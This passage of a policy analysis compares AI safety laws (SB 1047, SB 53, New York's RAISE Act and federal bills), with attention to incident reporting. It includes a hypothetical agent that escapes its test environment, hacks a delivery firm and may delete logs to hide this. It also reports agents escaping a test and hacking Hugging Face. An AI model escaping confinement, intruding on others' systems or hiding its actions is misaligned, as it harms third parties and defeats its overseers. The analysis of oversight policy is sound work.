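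METR's review was also limited. METR described it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments, but needing Anthropic's permission to publish made the review less independent. METR expects different terms in future.

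Anthropic and UK AISI have also arranged for METR to examine records of their incidents. Those records should be more informative than a company's summary, because METR can search them for behaviour that the company missed.

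## State laws on safety plans and incident reports

METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish its review, and the UK institute needs a company's agreement to test a model. In 2024 California's legislature tried to replace such arrangements with legal duties. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to test them, hire outside auditors and report incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which New York has since largely copied.

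### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the 2023 federal order, if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Because a model had to meet both conditions, cheaper computing would have narrowed the bill's coverage. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. At half that price, a model would need twice as many operations to qualify.

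The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have had to:

- before training, secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and publish a safety protocol explaining how they would test for critical harm and when they would shut the model down
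- before release, assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them
- every year from 2026, hire an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report
- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours

The bill also banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for a first violation of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

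### Can a law require tests that nobody has perfected?

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. A law binds competing companies alike, unlike a voluntary promise, which a company can drop when a competitor gets ahead.

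Opponents argued that the science was too immature to support such duties. If a model scored 70% on a biology test, its developer would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, with no agreed method for doing so. A careful developer that ran every available test might still not have known whether releasing its model was legal. In the month after the veto, the UK institute also described the science as too undeveloped for certifying models.

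Supporters could reply that the bill asked developers for "reasonable care" in testing, not proof. A court would have considered how a developer's protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Courts already judge surgeons and engineers this way, and the standard rises as methods improve. This is a good answer on the duty to test but a weaker one on the ban, which depended on whether the risk itself was unreasonable. A developer could have tested carefully and still broken the ban.

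Developers of open-weight models also objected that they would have had to consider what strangers might do after modifying a model, which is hard to foresee. But developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for others.

Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against the bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His veto message objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also wrote that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

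Governor Newsom's point about model size was sound, since training DeepSeek-V3 took only about 3% of the threshold amount of compute. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### SB 53 holds companies to their own plans

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. SB 53 followed these recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

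The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the law covers a model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned with another 4 × 10²⁵. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

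A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using models internally. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model.

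SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but does not require any particular test, threshold or outside evaluator. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A court can check whether the company followed its framework without deciding whether its tests are valid, which avoids much of the scientific problem. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. On their account, the law first generates evidence for later policies.

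But the approach favours vague promises. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that solves 24 of 40 hacking challenges, and another promises to consider its test results carefully. If both release models that solve 30, only the first has clearly broken the law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 1047's annual audits would have helped to check compliance.

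Whistleblowers therefore matter more under SB 53 than they would have under SB 1047, but SB 53 protects fewer of them. It bars retaliation only against employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk" of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). SB 1047 would have protected all employees, as well as contractors who worked on these risks. Under SB 53, an engineer who maintains servers and notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking but may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

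Only the Attorney General can enforce the main duties. The penalties are up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original version would have allowed fines of $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final Act cut these to $1 million and $3 million. It also dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety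 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
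| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's SB 53 in a few ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which should make vague promises riskier. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years, and pay the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. SB 53 gives no similar general power to California's emergency services office, which receives the reports there.

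### One escape under three laws

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 3 March 2027 a large developer discovers that its agent has left a test environment. The agent exploited a flaw in the software confining it, entered a delivery firm's servers with a stolen password and copied customer records. Nobody was hurt, and the clean-up will cost $2 million.

SB 53 requires a report only if this was a "critical safety incident", which has four definitions:

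| Definition in SB 53 | Does the escape fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or removal, resulting in death or injury | No. The weights were untouched and nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not. The damage is $2 million, and the law's threshold is over $1 billion |
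| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No. The company lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if the agent deceived the developer |

Deleting log entries to hide the escape would probably count as deception, though exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deceptive. The company would then have to decide whether its hacking test was "designed to elicit this behavior", and whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It would make both judgements itself and would have a reason to decide in its own favour.

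New York uses the same four definitions, so the company would not have to report the basic escape there either. If the agent had deleted the logs and the company concluded that the incident qualified, it would have until 18 March to tell California but only until 9 a.m. on 6 March to tell New York. New York's 72 hours can also begin before the company reaches a firm conclusion, once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Both states require companies to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

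SB 1047 would probably have required a report even without deception. The bill covered any event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" because a model acted without a user's request or because technical controls failed critically. The escape involved both. The company could argue that a break-in at a delivery firm doesn't make mass casualties more likely, but the same control failures might have allowed the agent to break into a power company.

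### The first year of SB 53

A very similar event happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

Near misses are often the best warning, because they are more common than disasters and reveal the same faults. If the US car safety regulator had asked only for reports of crashes with injuries, it would have received one about Avride's cars instead of 16.

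OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), but in August it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by early October the state had subpoenaed the company over the security risks of its agents. So the state could still demand answers, but only after learning of the hack some other way.

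A simple amendment would require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission. This requirement probably wouldn't overwhelm officials with trivial reports, as a broad definition of an incident could. Anthropic disclosed only four cases of unauthorised access after searching its test records. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

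The public doesn't know how many reports California has received. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes an online portal where companies and members of the public submit reports confidentially, and these are exempt from the state's public records law. The emergency services office must produce anonymised, combined figures every year from 1 January 2027. Those figures may still reveal little if the definition of a reportable incident excludes most failures.

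Outsiders have tried to enforce the frameworks by checking whether companies follow them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. The group could make the allegation because the framework was public and could be compared with OpenAI's own report on the model. But the two sides disagreed about what the framework required, because OpenAI had worded it ambiguously. California does not appear to have fined any company under SB 53 by early December 2026.

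### Attempts to override the states

In late 2025 the White House issued an order to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act to set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments and avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

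So far, the state laws differ only modestly. California and New York use the same thresholds and definition of an incident, and a company mostly has to file similar documents twice by different deadlines. Both states may also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted. The burden on companies would grow if more states wrote their own definitions. Singer and colleagues report that Illinois has already adopted a similar framework.

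In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for federal rules that would let states set stricter ones. They wanted binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

### Federal bills that would put evaluators inside companies

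By 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far the government would go:

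- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- A revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the July version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

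The scientific objection to SB 1047 is stronger against the MONITOR Act. A regulator would have to approve or reject every advanced model, although testers still have no agreed way to turn a score into a level of risk. Blocking a model only when testers have found a specific danger would require less scientific knowledge.

Evaluators inside a company could watch models during training and internal use, which is when the 2026 incidents happened, and could read records that METR had to ask for. But they might come to see things as the company does. US bank supervisors failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis even though they had kept examiners inside the largest banks for years. Companies would also worry about trade secrets, and security officials would worry about giving more people access to models that foreign governments want to steal.

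Staffing would be a problem under any of the three bills. Commerce's existing testing centre is short of money and leaders, and AI companies compete for the same experts. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. Even if Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those measures would not begin until the middle of 2028.
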